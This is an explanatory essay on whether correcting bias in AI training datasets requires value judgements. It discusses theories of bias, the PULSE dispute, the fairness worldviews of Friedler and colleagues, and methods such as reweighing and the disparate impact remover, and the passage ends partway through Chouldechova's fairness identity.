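# Can Bias in Training Data Be Removed Without Value Judgements? Neutrality and Diversity in Datasets

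## What do bias, diversity and neutrality mean for a dataset?

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. These examples, which might be captioned photographs, web pages, loan files or arrest records, are its training data. When the data is skewed, the model is usually skewed in the same way, so people who build datasets try to correct them by changing the balance between groups, filtering out some material, fixing labels or collecting more data. Some philosophers and machine-learning researchers treat this work as repair, like recalibrating a scale. Others hold that people must first decide what the data ought to look like, and that this decision is partly moral or political.

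### How training data shapes a model

A developer chooses what the model should predict, such as whether a student will finish a degree, and how to measure its error. The model starts with mostly arbitrary internal numbers. It predicts the answers for a batch of examples, compares its predictions with the recorded answers, and adjusts its numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the numbers encode whatever patterns in the examples helped it predict the answers. The procedure does not distinguish patterns that reflect a student's ability from patterns that reflect how the university treated that student.

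*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021), a survey for philosophers, describes trained models as partial mirrors of the statistics in past records. In its student example, racism at a university has held some students back, so the university's records show minority students succeeding less often, and a standard learning program will predict a lower chance of success for later minority applicants. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, a 2026 paper on risk prediction, describes the same mechanism in tools that predict rearrest. Traits correlated with being Black improve accuracy on arrest records, so the model gives higher risk scores to people who have them.

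Having too few examples of a group also does damage. Most error measures average over all the examples, so mistakes about a small group barely change the result. If 95 of 100 training faces come from one group, a model can get the other five all wrong and still score 95%.

For a long time, researchers mostly made assumptions about how much of a model's bias comes from its data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured this for gender. LAION-400M is a collection of some 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train CLIP models, which match pictures with text. The team used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million figures in those images. About 42% of the figures looked male and 35% female, with the rest unclear or mixed. Among images whose captions contained a word connected with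 crime, the share of men was 57% above its usual level, the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% above, and the share of people perceived as White was 22% below.

To compare the data with the models, Girrbach and colleagues took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "client", and calculated the share of women in the single-gender images whose captions contained each word. They compared that share with how strongly a CLIP model associated the word with pictures of women as opposed to pictures of men. A linear fit using this crude measure accounted for between 57% and 71% of the variation in the model's gender association, depending on which photographs they used to test it. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a larger sister collection, the figure was about 64%. These are correlations, since they did not retrain any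 model on altered data. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the relevant captions went with pictures of non-white people.

### Statistical bias and social bias

"Biased" has two meanings in this field, and a dataset can be biased in one sense but not the other. Statistical bias is a systematic difference between a sample or estimate and the true value in a stated population. Social bias is a pattern that disadvantages or demeans a social group, whether or not the pattern is statistically accurate. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) make nearly the same distinction in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. They describe statistical bias as a mismatch between the data and the current world, caused by poor sampling or measurement, and "societal bias" as an objectionable social structure that even representative, accurate data reflects.

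*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) uses redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages to neighbourhoods because of who lives there, to show that data can be free of statistical bias and still reflect discrimination. Suppose a file lists, without error, where every family in a city lives and whether it owns its home. The file has no statistical bias, but many of the families live where they do because of racial discrimination in housing, and a model that learns from the file to recommend homes or set loan terms would carry that pattern forward. If residents of one district returned fewer census forms than everybody else, the file would misdescribe actual housing, which is statistical bias. A better survey would correct that error but not the effects of redlining, which it would only record more precisely.

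Web data often fail in the other way, by misrepresenting the world. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the US workforce, but that women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. When the researchers had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names, it made the women 1.6 years younger on average and gave them almost a year less experience. Measured against the workforce, the online pictures are statistically biased, and a hiring tool that repeats the pattern adds social bias. Yet some of the pictures come from the film database IMDb, where ages are public record and female celebrities really are 6.5 years younger on average than male ones. Those pictures may represent film stars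 accurately and still be biased as a sample of working people.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case in medicine. American health systems used a program to choose patients for extra help, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The program predicted the cost of care, and because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Even if the bills recorded spending accurately, they were a poor measure of medical need.

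Calling a dataset biased means comparing it with a standard of correctness. For statistical bias, the standard is usually the population that the dataset is supposed to represent (the reference population) or a true value that the records are supposed to capture. For social bias, it is some idea of how groups ought to fare or to appear. Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias, at its most neutral, as systematic deviation from a norm or standard, though philosophers have rival accounts of what bias is.

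Diversity, the usual remedy, is similarly underspecified. A diverse dataset covers many of the differences among people or things, but one person may want equal shares for every category, another shares that match some population, and a third larger shares for those whom a dominant group has crowded out.

### What "neutral" can mean

In the strongest sense, a dataset or method is neutral if nobody's moral or political values have influenced it. Fazelpour and Danks discuss a version of this idea called the "neutrality thesis". On this view, algorithms are mathematical objects, so only their use can be judged ethically, just as a hammer isn't biased even though people can use it in biased ways. Fazelpour and Danks doubt the thesis, partly because developers nearly always tune an algorithm to do well on some measure of success, and choosing that measure means ranking some results above others.

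Neutrality can also mean even-handedness between contested views. A broadcaster that gives rival parties equal airtime is neutral in this way, even though its editors care about fairness. A collection of texts might be even-handed about abortion if it held similar amounts of serious writing from the opposing sides. Even-handedness is harder when a model needs one definite target. Fazelpour and Danks point out that people at the same university put different weight on keeping students enrolled, making up for past inequities and getting a return on spending. People with different values can sometimes settle on the same policy in politics, but different values almost always require different targets for a model, and those targets produce different models.

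The most modest meaning of neutrality is conditional neutrality, in which a technical step is neutral relative to a goal that someone else has set. Suppose a city asks a statistician to make a survey match its population by sex. If women are half of the city but a quarter of the sample, each woman's answers must count 0.50 / 0.25 = 2 times and each man's 0.50 / 0.75 = two-thirds of a time. A statistician would get the same weights whatever their views on feminism. But the city chose to use its population as the comparison, and to balance the sample by sex rather than age or income. Mitchell and colleagues observe that much technical work on fairness similarly takes as given the social objective, the people whom the model will affect and the decisions open to whoever uses it. Each of these is a choice that somebody made.

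Much of the disagreement arises because people switch between these meanings. An engineer who calls a balancing method neutral and a critic who calls it political could both be right. The engineer may mean only that the calculation favours nobody once the target is fixed, while the critic may be talking about the target.

### The PULSE dispute of 2020

The best-known public argument over these questions began with a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) had presented a program from Duke University that turns a tiny, blocky image of a face into a sharp one. The program searches the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can produce until it finds one that shrinks to the blurry input. Many different faces shrink to the same few pixels, so this does not recover the original face. StyleGAN was trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a set of photographs from Flickr.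 On 20 June 2020 a Twitter user ran PULSE on the photograph of Obama and posted the result, which was a white man.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, wrote that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He said the system made everyone look white because it was trained mainly on photographs of white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had helped to show that commercial face-analysis software did worst on darker-skinned women, replied that she was sick of this framing. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote, as quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020). She pointed LeCun to a tutorial she had just given at a computer-vision conference.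 Its message, Khari Johnson reported for VentureBeat that month, was that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", because it is also about society.

LeCun answered on 22 June with a thread of 17 tweets, which Andrey Kurenkov collected in The Gradient's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020). He wrote that if he had meant to blame data alone, he would have said that systems are biased *only* when data is biased. He listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features a system uses, the model's architecture, the training objective and how people deploy the system. He still maintained that the bias in this case came from the data, and that data is the primary source of bias in modern systems generally, which learn their own features from raw input. He had suggested that the most efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category of example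 appears in training.

The researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi objected that even with the whole American population as training data, the choice of error measure would affect how many faces came out white. David Ha of Google argued that telling engineers to retrain on better data does little good as long as the field measures its progress on biased data. By then much of the argument was about how LeCun had spoken to Gebru. He had ended the thread by asking for a "non-emotional" discussion, and many readers thought he was condescending to a Black woman who was an expert on the subject. On 25 June he wrote that he admired Gebru's work and was sorry that his way of communicating had become the story. Gebru replied that he had not owned up to the problem. LeCun left Twitter that Sunday.

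Meanwhile, the Duke team had looked for the cause. They varied the region in which PULSE searches and restarted the search from many random points, but neither seemed to matter. They also tested whether PULSE failed more often on some groups, using 100 faces from each. It found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of White ones and 90.2% of Latino ones, differences they considered too small to be the main explanation. The remaining candidate was StyleGAN, whose generated faces were 72.6% White and 10.1% Black, according to another study they cite. This evidence supports LeCun's narrow claim fairly well, but the team did not retrain StyleGAN on other faces, so his Senegal example remained untested. They also note that generators of this type tend to neglect the rarer parts of their training data, which may have made the skew worse. They report that the standard test set in their field was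 almost 90% White, so a problem like this could easily go unnoticed. The choice of that test set, and others' acceptance of it, are closer to what Gebru was complaining about.

### The argument in steps

As the Senegal example illustrates, PULSE fills in the details missing from a blurry image with whatever is common in its training set. Changing the data can therefore change the program's default but not remove it. LeCun's equal frequencies are one way to define an unbiased mixture of faces, but they require a list of categories to equalise.

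Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020) write in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that most technical methods for addressing bias try to rebalance data and make it neutral with respect to traits such as race or gender. They argue that this cannot succeed because assembling data about people is a "political act of curating a world-view".

1. To call a dataset biased is to say that it departs from some standard of correctness.
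2. To correct the bias, someone has to choose which differences the data should cover and how much of each it should contain.
3. Technique alone supplies neither the standard nor these choices. A program can move a dataset towards a target, but it cannot show that the target was the right one.
4. Correcting bias in a dataset is therefore not value-neutral.

The move from the third step to the fourth relies on a premise that usually goes unstated, which is that whatever supplies the standard and the choices includes a judgement about what is good or fair. In the conclusion, "value-neutral" has the strong sense of not being influenced by anyone's values. The statistician with the survey weights can accept all four steps and still say that she favoured no side in her own arithmetic.

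## Can a dataset be called biased without saying what it should contain?

The argument's first step was that calling a dataset biased means comparing it with a standard. Only one of the two main philosophical theories of bias directly supports that step. Under the other, a bias can exist without any standard, but the theory doesn't determine which biases to remove.

### Two theories of bias

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, so on his view a random slip is not a bias. In *Varieties of Bias*, Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) calls this the norm-theoretic account and compares it with the functional account that she and Louise Antony defend. On Kelly's account, the norm can be moral, practical or epistemic (concerning knowledge and evidence). An admissions officer breaks an epistemic norm if he ignores a woman's excellent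 mathematics grades, and a moral one if he refuses to consider her because he does not respect women.

Kelly's account explains why arguments about bias are hard to settle. Two people can agree on every fact about a dataset and still disagree about whether it is biased, because they apply different norms. People also tend to check their own opinions against their own norms, so they usually conclude that they are unbiased.

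On the functional account, every learner needs something besides the evidence to narrow the choice of conclusions, because the evidence nearly always fits more than one. Antony and Johnson call that something a bias. Johnson's main example is eyesight. A bump lit from above, a hollow lit from below and a flat drawing of a shaded circle can all send the same light to the eye. People see a bump or a hollow, depending on the shading, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. The assumption misleads them about the drawing but helps them nearly everywhere else. Tom Mitchell described a similar idea in machine learning in 1980, calling it "inductive bias", an assumption that a program needs in order to predict anything about new cases.

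Rudolph, Shech and Tamir object in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* that the functional account counts good science as biased. A chemist who has seen one sample of bismuth melt at 271°C will expect all bismuth to do so, but won't generalise this way about wax, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures. Most people would call this knowledge of chemistry rather than bias. Johnson can accept the example, since she wants a useful theoretical concept more than a match with everyday speech, and she doesn't use "bias" as a criticism. She also accepts that her theory needs a further account of what separates good biases from bad ones.

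Suppose someone asks an image generator for "a chief executive". The request does not specify a sex, but the program has to draw somebody. It could follow a rule of always drawing men, or of drawing men and women equally often. Either rule settles what the request left open, and both are biases in the functional sense. A developer can replace one with the other but cannot avoid having some such rule, and needs a norm to prefer either.

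Technical definitions often have the norm built in. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in language models, counts a model as biased if, for some set *S* of inputs,

$$D_f(y \mid x \in S) \neq D_{Y^*}(y \mid x \in S)$$

in a structured and repeatable way. The left side is how often the model gives each answer *y*. The right side is how often each answer occurs in a reference distribution of "intended, justified, or normatively fair" responses. An engineer can measure the left side by running the model, but somebody has to choose the right side.

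### A thousand chief executives

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pictures captioned "chief executive", and 450 of them show women. Whether women are under-represented depends on the comparison.

The American Institute for Boys and Men's *jobs by gender* reports that men held 55% of US jobs in the management group that includes chief executives in 2024, so women held 45%. Women's share works out at about 46% in US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for a slightly different group, management, business and financial operations. Both groups include many people who run a department rather than a company. Women led a much smaller share of the largest companies, 5% of the Fortune 500 in 2018, according to a figure that Deery and Bailey (2022) quote in *The Bias Dilemma*. The rest of the comparison assumes, for illustration, that women are 30% of chief executives worldwide and 15% in the country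 where the dataset's users live.

| Standard of correctness | Women expected in 1,000 pictures | Result for a set with 450 women |
|---|---|---|
| US managers, 2024 (45%) | 450 | Matches |
| Heads of Fortune 500 companies, 2018 (5%) | 50 | 400 too many |
| Chief executives worldwide (30%, supposed) | 300 | 150 too many |
| Chief executives in the users' country (15%, supposed) | 150 | 300 too many |
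| Equal shares (50%) | 500 | 50 too few |

The same set of pictures matches one standard, has nine times as many women as a second calls for, and has too few by a third. Adding 100 pictures of women would meet the equal-shares standard, with 550 out of 1,100, but would move the set further from every other standard in the table.

The year matters as well. Men held 87% of the jobs in the same US management group in 1968, so a set with 130 women would have matched it then. A developer who gathers photographs from several decades has to decide which decade the set should represent.

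Using equal shares avoids the choice of country and year, but the developer must still choose which jobs to equalise. In 2025, women were 7.7% of American workers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics category that covers truck drivers and driver/sales workers. A developer who equalises the shares for executives but not for drivers must think the two jobs differ in some way that matters, perhaps because executives have power and status.

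Kelly's account of harmless biases helps sort out these results. People call a coin biased without blaming it, and he explains that the coin breaks a symmetry they expected between heads and tails. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) applies this idea to AI and advises anyone who calls a system biased to specify which symmetry it breaks and whether breaking it is bad. The pictures of executives could preserve a symmetry between women and men or one between the pictures and the population, but they can't preserve both when the population itself is unequal.

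### Deery and Bailey's dilemma

Deery and Bailey distinguish two ways a model or its outputs can be right. They are descriptively accurate if they reflect the world as it is, and normatively correct if they reflect the world as it ought to be, according to some view. Their main example is word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways end up close together. Researchers had found that such a model could complete "man is to woman as king is to" with "queen", but also "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Deery and Bailey argue that the second answer is normatively wrong because the model has accurately learned how people write.

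Removing the pattern can destroy accurate information that people need, including information about injustice, but leaving it in can spread the prejudice. Deery and Bailey illustrate the first problem with an imaginary camera, the iBlur, which blurs anything morally objectionable. It would blur a man robbing a shop, and the police would have no picture of his face. An image search that showed equal numbers of male and female chief executives could hide how few women run large companies. One that showed 5% women would keep that information but could strengthen the assumption that a chief executive is a man.

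But they doubt that real search engines face this choice. The company's priorities and users who manipulate the rankings affect search results, so the results may not be accurate to begin with, in which case there is no accuracy to sacrifice. The dilemma arises only if a system gives objectionable outputs because it is descriptively accurate.

Deery and Bailey generally prefer to leave the model alone and correct its outputs. They compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a screen, which keeps the judges' prejudices from affecting the result without having to remove those prejudices. The right correction varies with the task. If a speaker says that a wife should be as obedient as a slave, speech-recognition software has to transcribe the sentence, but a chatbot should not offer it as advice. Google took a similar approach in 2018, when its translation program began offering both "he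 is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence whose pronoun has no gender.

Correcting outputs makes sense when one model serves many purposes. A developer could keep an accurate set of executives for research on inequality and show a different mixture to someone designing a school poster. But someone still has to decide what the poster should show, so the method only postpones the normative choice. It also depends on the people who build applications on the model because, as Deery and Bailey point out, the developers who release it may never learn about many of those applications.

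Judging whether a dataset is descriptively accurate requires choosing a population, since data can be accurate about one population and not another. The IMDb pictures, for example, can be accurate about film stars but not about people in general. Deery and Bailey discuss the same problem in language models trained on sites such as Reddit. Choosing a population need not involve a moral judgement, because it might depend only on what the developer wants the data for.

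### Where does "de-biasing" end?

Rudolph, Shech and Tamir criticise the word "de-biasing" because it implies that a technique could reach an unbiased state independent of context and norms. They distinguish three kinds of bias according to the generalisation behind each, and removing one kind can leave the others in place.

The first kind of bias is a false generalisation. About 85% of American nurses were women in 2017, so a model that linked "nurse" with female pronouns 95% of the time would overstate the proportion of women. Lowering the figure to 85% would remove this error, but the model could still have the second kind of bias, which is reliance on a generalisation that is true but fragile. The 85% figure may result from social arrangements that steer women towards nursing and men away from it, in which case the generalisation would fail if those arrangements changed, and may already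 fail in another country.

The third kind involves a generalisation that is true and stable. Women are on average shorter than men, and this would probably remain so under different social arrangements. A coach who rejects a woman from a basketball team on that basis, without watching her play, still treats her unfairly. Rudolph and colleagues argue that this fault is moral, so better statistics would not reveal it, but they do not say that developers should always remove this kind of information.

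Matching the pictures of executives to the current American share would address only the first kind of bias. A developer who stops there has accepted today's distribution as good enough for the purpose. Going further requires a different target.

One could avoid the difficulty by using "bias" only for inaccuracy and giving other problems a different name. Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, propose something close to this. They imagine a school curriculum designed with data on every child in the world. The data would represent every group in its true proportion, but a curriculum that made the same demands of every child would fail many disabled children. They call this discrimination, not bias. That is clearer, but it still requires a value judgement, because they define discrimination as distinguishing between people along irrelevant dimensions, and someone has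 to decide which dimensions are relevant to a child's education.

### Two worldviews about the same data

Even accuracy is hard to establish when a dataset measures something that nobody can observe directly. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the qualities a decision maker cares about, such as ability or perseverance (the construct space), from the data that stand in for them, such as test scores (the observed space). People have to make an assumption to get from one to the other, and the paper describes two common ones.

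The first is "what you see is what you get". It holds that the measurements preserve the real differences between people almost exactly. For any two people *p* and *q*,

$$|d_{\text{real}}(p,q) - d_{\text{measured}}(p,q)| \le \varepsilon$$

where *d* is how far apart the two people are and ε is a small number such as 0.01. The second assumption, "we're all equal", holds that groups have nearly the same distribution of the real qualities. If their scores differ noticeably, the process that produced the scores has distorted them.

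Suppose a company wants a program to help select its next chief executive, and its file of past leadership assessments gives men an average of 60 and women an average of 50. In the simplest case,

measured gap = real gap + distortion.

The measured gap of 10 is the sum of real differences and distortion. On the first worldview the split is 10 + 0, and on the second it is 0 + 10. Friedler and colleagues allow that both can occur together, so it could also be 4 + 6. Assessing ten times as many people in the same way would give a more precise figure for the gap but would not show how to divide it.

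If the company adds 10 points to every woman's score, it corrects an injustice in the second case but creates one in the first. If it leaves the scores alone, it treats people fairly in the first case but leaves the injustice in place in the second. Friedler and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Methods that give similar decisions to people with similar measurements can be fair if what you see is what you get, but they discriminate if the measurements favour one group. Methods that equalise decisions across groups avoid discrimination if the groups really are equal, but they are unfair if what you see is what you get.

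*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) agrees that the worldviews are the real source of conflict, but does not tie each worldview to one type of method. Equal calibration, for instance, requires a given risk score to correspond to the same chance of the outcome in every group. It compares groups, but it suits the first worldview because it allows them to have different results when their recorded base rates differ.

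A different kind of evidence can sometimes help. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college-entrance test, work differently for African-American students, which is a reason to suspect distortion in the scores. In the healthcare case, researchers could compare spending with patients' illnesses. In other cases there is little to compare the data with, and *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of reoffending. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, arrest records will exaggerate that group's reoffending, but the true rate usually can't be measured.

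"We're all equal" can also be read as a moral claim, which no evidence about ability could refute. On this reading, the groups may really differ today because of things outside people's control, such as the quality of their local schools, but a decision maker may think it right to treat them as equal anyway. Friedler and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same whether the claim is moral or factual. A company can therefore apply the formula without saying which claim it believes.

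### Biases that are plain errors

The obvious objection is that much data cleaning is nothing like this. Wrong labels, readings from broken sensors and accidental duplicates can be fixed without a theory of justice. Waters and Honenberger put such cases in a separate class, which they call error biases.

The objection is right about many cases. If a caption in the set of executives names the wrong person as the boss, it is wrong whatever one thinks about women in business. Deery and Bailey had Google's program translate "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and back, and the second sentence returned as "She is a nurse." That is a sexist pattern, but it is also a mistranslation, and accuracy is reason enough to correct it. People with opposite politics can also agree that there is a gap in the American labour figures, because the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR,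 2026) notes that the averages for 2025 leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection.

Random measurement error is a similar case. Friedler and colleagues note that standard statistical methods can deal with noise that affects everyone alike. On Kelly's account, all these corrections still rely on a norm, so the first step of the argument holds. But the norm in these cases is accuracy, so they contradict the unstated premise that the standard always includes a judgement about what is good or fair. The conclusion that correcting bias is never value-neutral is therefore too strong as it stands.

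It is less clear how many cases the objection covers, because whether some apparent errors are really errors depends on what the dataset is for. Suppose that 100 of the 450 pictures of women are copies of a single photograph. Deleting 99 of them leaves 351 pictures of women out of 901, which lowers their share from 45% to 39%. If the set should represent executives, each person should count once and the copies are errors. But if it should represent what people see online, a photograph that appears a hundred times should perhaps count a hundred times. A program can find the duplicates, but the developer has to specify what the set should represent before the program can classify them as errors.

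Errors that fall mainly on one group are harder still, as the leadership scores showed, because there may be no independent record to check them against. Even where a check is possible, somebody has to think of making it. Deery and Bailey discuss Kodak film, whose developers matched skin tones to an image of a white model, so that darker skin came out badly. By the standard of accuracy, this was a fault in the film. Kodak could have made film sensitive to a wider range of skin tones, but the people who set the standard image had not treated dark skin as something the film needed to reproduce accurately.

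## What do methods for removing bias take as given?

A developer who has decided that a dataset is biased can choose among hundreds of published methods for correcting for the bias. Some change the data before training, some change the training procedure, and some adjust the model's predictions afterwards. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), who propose a standard information sheet for these methods in *BiMi Sheets*, point out that each method contains many design choices, including a definition of fairness, so a method built for one setting may not suit another. Some of the methods that change the data need only a little arithmetic, but somebody has to choose the groups and the target first, as with the survey weights.

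### Reweighing

One of the best-known methods is reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders (2011) set out in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. It leaves the records as they are but makes some count for more than others during training, so that outcome and sensitive attribute become statistically independent. In a hiring file, this means that knowing an applicant's sex would no longer help anyone guess whether the applicant got the job. Each combination of group and outcome gets the weight

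$$w = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group and outcome})}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination if group and outcome were independent, and the bottom is the share that do have it. A combination that is rarer than it would be under independence gets a weight above 1, and a more common one gets a weight below 1.

Suppose a company has records of 1,000 applicants. It accepted 300 of the 600 men (50%) and 100 of the 400 women (25%), or 40% of all applicants. If acceptance were independent of sex, accepted women would make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the records. They make up 10%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.16 / 0.10 = 1.6.

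| Applicants | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 100 | 16% | 10% | 1.6 | 160 |
| Rejected women | 300 | 24% | 30% | 0.8 | 240 |
| Accepted men | 300 | 24% | 30% | 0.8 | 240 |
| Rejected men | 300 | 36% | 30% | 1.2 | 360 |

In the weighted file, 160 of 400 women and 240 of 600 men are accepted, so both groups have a 40% acceptance rate. During training, a mistake about an accepted woman now counts twice as much as a mistake about an accepted man.

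This calculation depends on several earlier decisions. Kamiran and Calders measure discrimination as the men's acceptance rate minus the women's, though they acknowledge that one could argue just as well for a ratio. They aim for a difference of zero. They also keep the overall acceptance rate fixed, because loans and university places are limited. Without that condition, the company could make the rates equal by accepting 100 more women (50% for both) or by rejecting 150 more men (25% for both).

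Software hides most of these decisions. The reweighing function in AIF360, a free toolkit from IBM, has two settings, one for privileged groups and one for unprivileged groups.

### The same applicants, sorted by job

Now suppose that the company was hiring for two different jobs.

| Job | Men applying | Men accepted | Women applying | Women accepted | Acceptance rate, both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
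| A | 400 | 280 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| B | 200 | 20 | 300 | 30 | 10% |

These are the same 1,000 people, with the same totals of 300 accepted men and 100 accepted women. But within each job, women and men were accepted at the same rate. If the company calculates the weights separately for each job, every weight is 1, so reweighing changes nothing.

If it uses the original weights anyway, it creates a new gap. In the weighted file, the acceptance rate for job A becomes 82% for women and 61% for men, and for job B, 18% and 7%. A model that can see both sex and job could learn from this file to prefer a woman to an equally good man who wants the same job.

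So an accepted woman should have a weight of 1 if the choice of job is a legitimate explanation for the gap, and 1.6 if it is part of the unfairness. The formula doesn't determine which it is. Part of the question is factual, and an investigator might discover that recruiters had advertised job A only to men or had talked women out of applying. But suppose the women applied for job B because its hours let them collect their children from school. One person may think the company isn't responsible for that choice. Another may think that women do an unfair share of childcare, and that a company shouldn't build a hiring program that turns this into a lasting disadvantage. They could agree on every fact about the applicants and still want different weights.

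Kamiran and Calders' example of reweighing has the same feature. Four of the five men and two of the five women who applied for jobs were accepted, so reweighing gives accepted women a weight of 1.5 and accepted men 0.75. Their table also gives the type of job. Every man and woman who applied for a board position got it. In healthcare, the only woman was accepted, as was one of the two men. The other three women applied for jobs in education and were rejected, and no man applied for one. Ten people are too few to show anything about hiring, but a dataset of ten thousand with the same proportions would produce the same weights.

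Kamiran and Calders took up this problem with a third researcher. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), argue that methods which equalise overall acceptance rates can overshoot and discriminate against the group that was ahead. They cite graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but a comparison within departments found a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply where admission was harder for everyone. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore split the gap into two parts:

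total difference = explainable difference + bad discrimination.

Žliobaitė and colleagues remove only the part of a difference between groups that an "explanatory attribute", such as the department, doesn't account for. They write that there is "no objective truth" about which attribute to use, so the law or experts in the field must decide. In a file of American census records, for example, women worked 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4, which seems a reasonable explanation for some of the difference in income. Whether a person is recorded as a husband or a wife explains much more of the difference, but mainly because it also shows the person's sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave it to lawyers to decide whether that explanation is acceptable.

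Removing bias takes more than choosing the attribute. In another of their examples, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a university. Medicine accepts 15% of its 800 female applicants and 25% of its 200 male ones, while computer science accepts 35% of its 200 women and 45% of its 800 men. Overall, 19% of women and 41% of men get in, a gap of 22 percentage points. To find out how much of this gap the choice of programme explains, one needs to know what each programme's acceptance rate would have been without discrimination.

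Žliobaitė and colleagues take the average of the male and female rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates 24% of women and 36% of men would get in, so 12 points are explainable and 10 are bad. If we instead use the share of all applicants that each programme accepted, 17% and 43%, then 15.6 points are explainable and 6.4 are bad. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this option because discrimination against women has already lowered the overall rate in the programme that more women apply to. This is a good reason, but it depends on their model of the discrimination, in which the university adds a fixed bonus to men's scores and subtracts the same amount from women's. They also assume that the past discrimination acted on sex directly. In the company's case, that would mean assuming that nobody had steered women towards job B.

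The same question arises in audits of finished systems. Ferrara (2026), in the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that a ranking may be correlated with sex only because sex is correlated with something relevant to the task, such as education. A test for equal rates would still flag the ranking. Ferrara proposes testing whether the ranking depends on sex after controlling for other information about each person. This is a better test, but the auditor faces the same problem as the company and has to decide which information to control for.

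### Repairing attributes and swapping words

Unlike reweighing, which changes how much each record counts, the disparate impact remover changes what the records contain. Michael Feldman and colleagues introduced the method in 2015. Its name comes from American discrimination law, where a rule has a disparate impact if it applies to everyone but disadvantages one group much more than others. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) explains that the method modifies each attribute until its distribution is similar in both groups. A model trained on the modified data should then rely on information that is independent of group membership.

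The remover does this by comparing each person with others in their own group. Suppose the middle-ranking man in a dataset has a leadership score of 60 and the middle-ranking woman has 50. The remover might give both of them 55. It would also give the same score to a man and a woman who each outscore 90% of their own sex. The ranking within each sex stays the same.

A person has to tell the program which groups to compare, which attributes to repair and how far to move the values, since a repair can be partial. Choosing the attributes raises the question of legitimate explanations again, because someone must decide whether to repair years of experience. The method also treats equal rank within a group as equal merit, which fits the "we're all equal" worldview but not the other one. The implementation tested in *Through the Data Management Lens* alters the test data as well as the training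 data, so a new applicant's scores would change too.

For text, developers can use counterfactual data augmentation. Leavy and colleagues mention one form of it, swapping the gender of the people in a text, among the remedies for stereotypes in language data. If a sentence reads "he is a surgeon", the program adds a copy that reads "she is a surgeon". A collection of 100 sentences about nurses, 85 with "she" and 15 with "he", becomes a collection of 200, with 100 of each. The target is equal shares for every occupation, whatever the proportions in the actual workforce. A developer who wanted the text to match the workforce would have to swap only some sentences.

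Someone has to write the program's list of word pairs. "He" and "she" are easy, but the developer must also decide whether "Mary" should become "John", and which sentences to leave alone. Swapping the gendered words would make both "She gave birth to twins" and "she was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" false. Religion is harder than sex because there are more than two options. A sentence about a church could become one about a mosque, a synagogue or a temple, and the developer has to choose which to include and how often.

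### Choosing what to equalise

Reweighing and the disparate impact remover both aim for equal acceptance rates across groups, a criterion called statistical parity or demographic parity. Other criteria compare mistakes. A developer might want the model to be wrong equally often about qualified members of each group, or want its positive predictions to be equally likely to be correct for each group. Each criterion seems like a reasonable definition of unbiased, but a model usually can't meet them all at once.

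The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why with a short identity. Consider a program that flags people as likely to be arrested again. For any one group, let

- *p* be the base rate, the share of the group that is in fact arrested again;
- PPV be the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are arrested again;
- FNR be the false negative rate, the share of those arrested again whom the program failed to flag;
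- FPR be the false positive rate, the share of those not arrested again whom the program flagged.

Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

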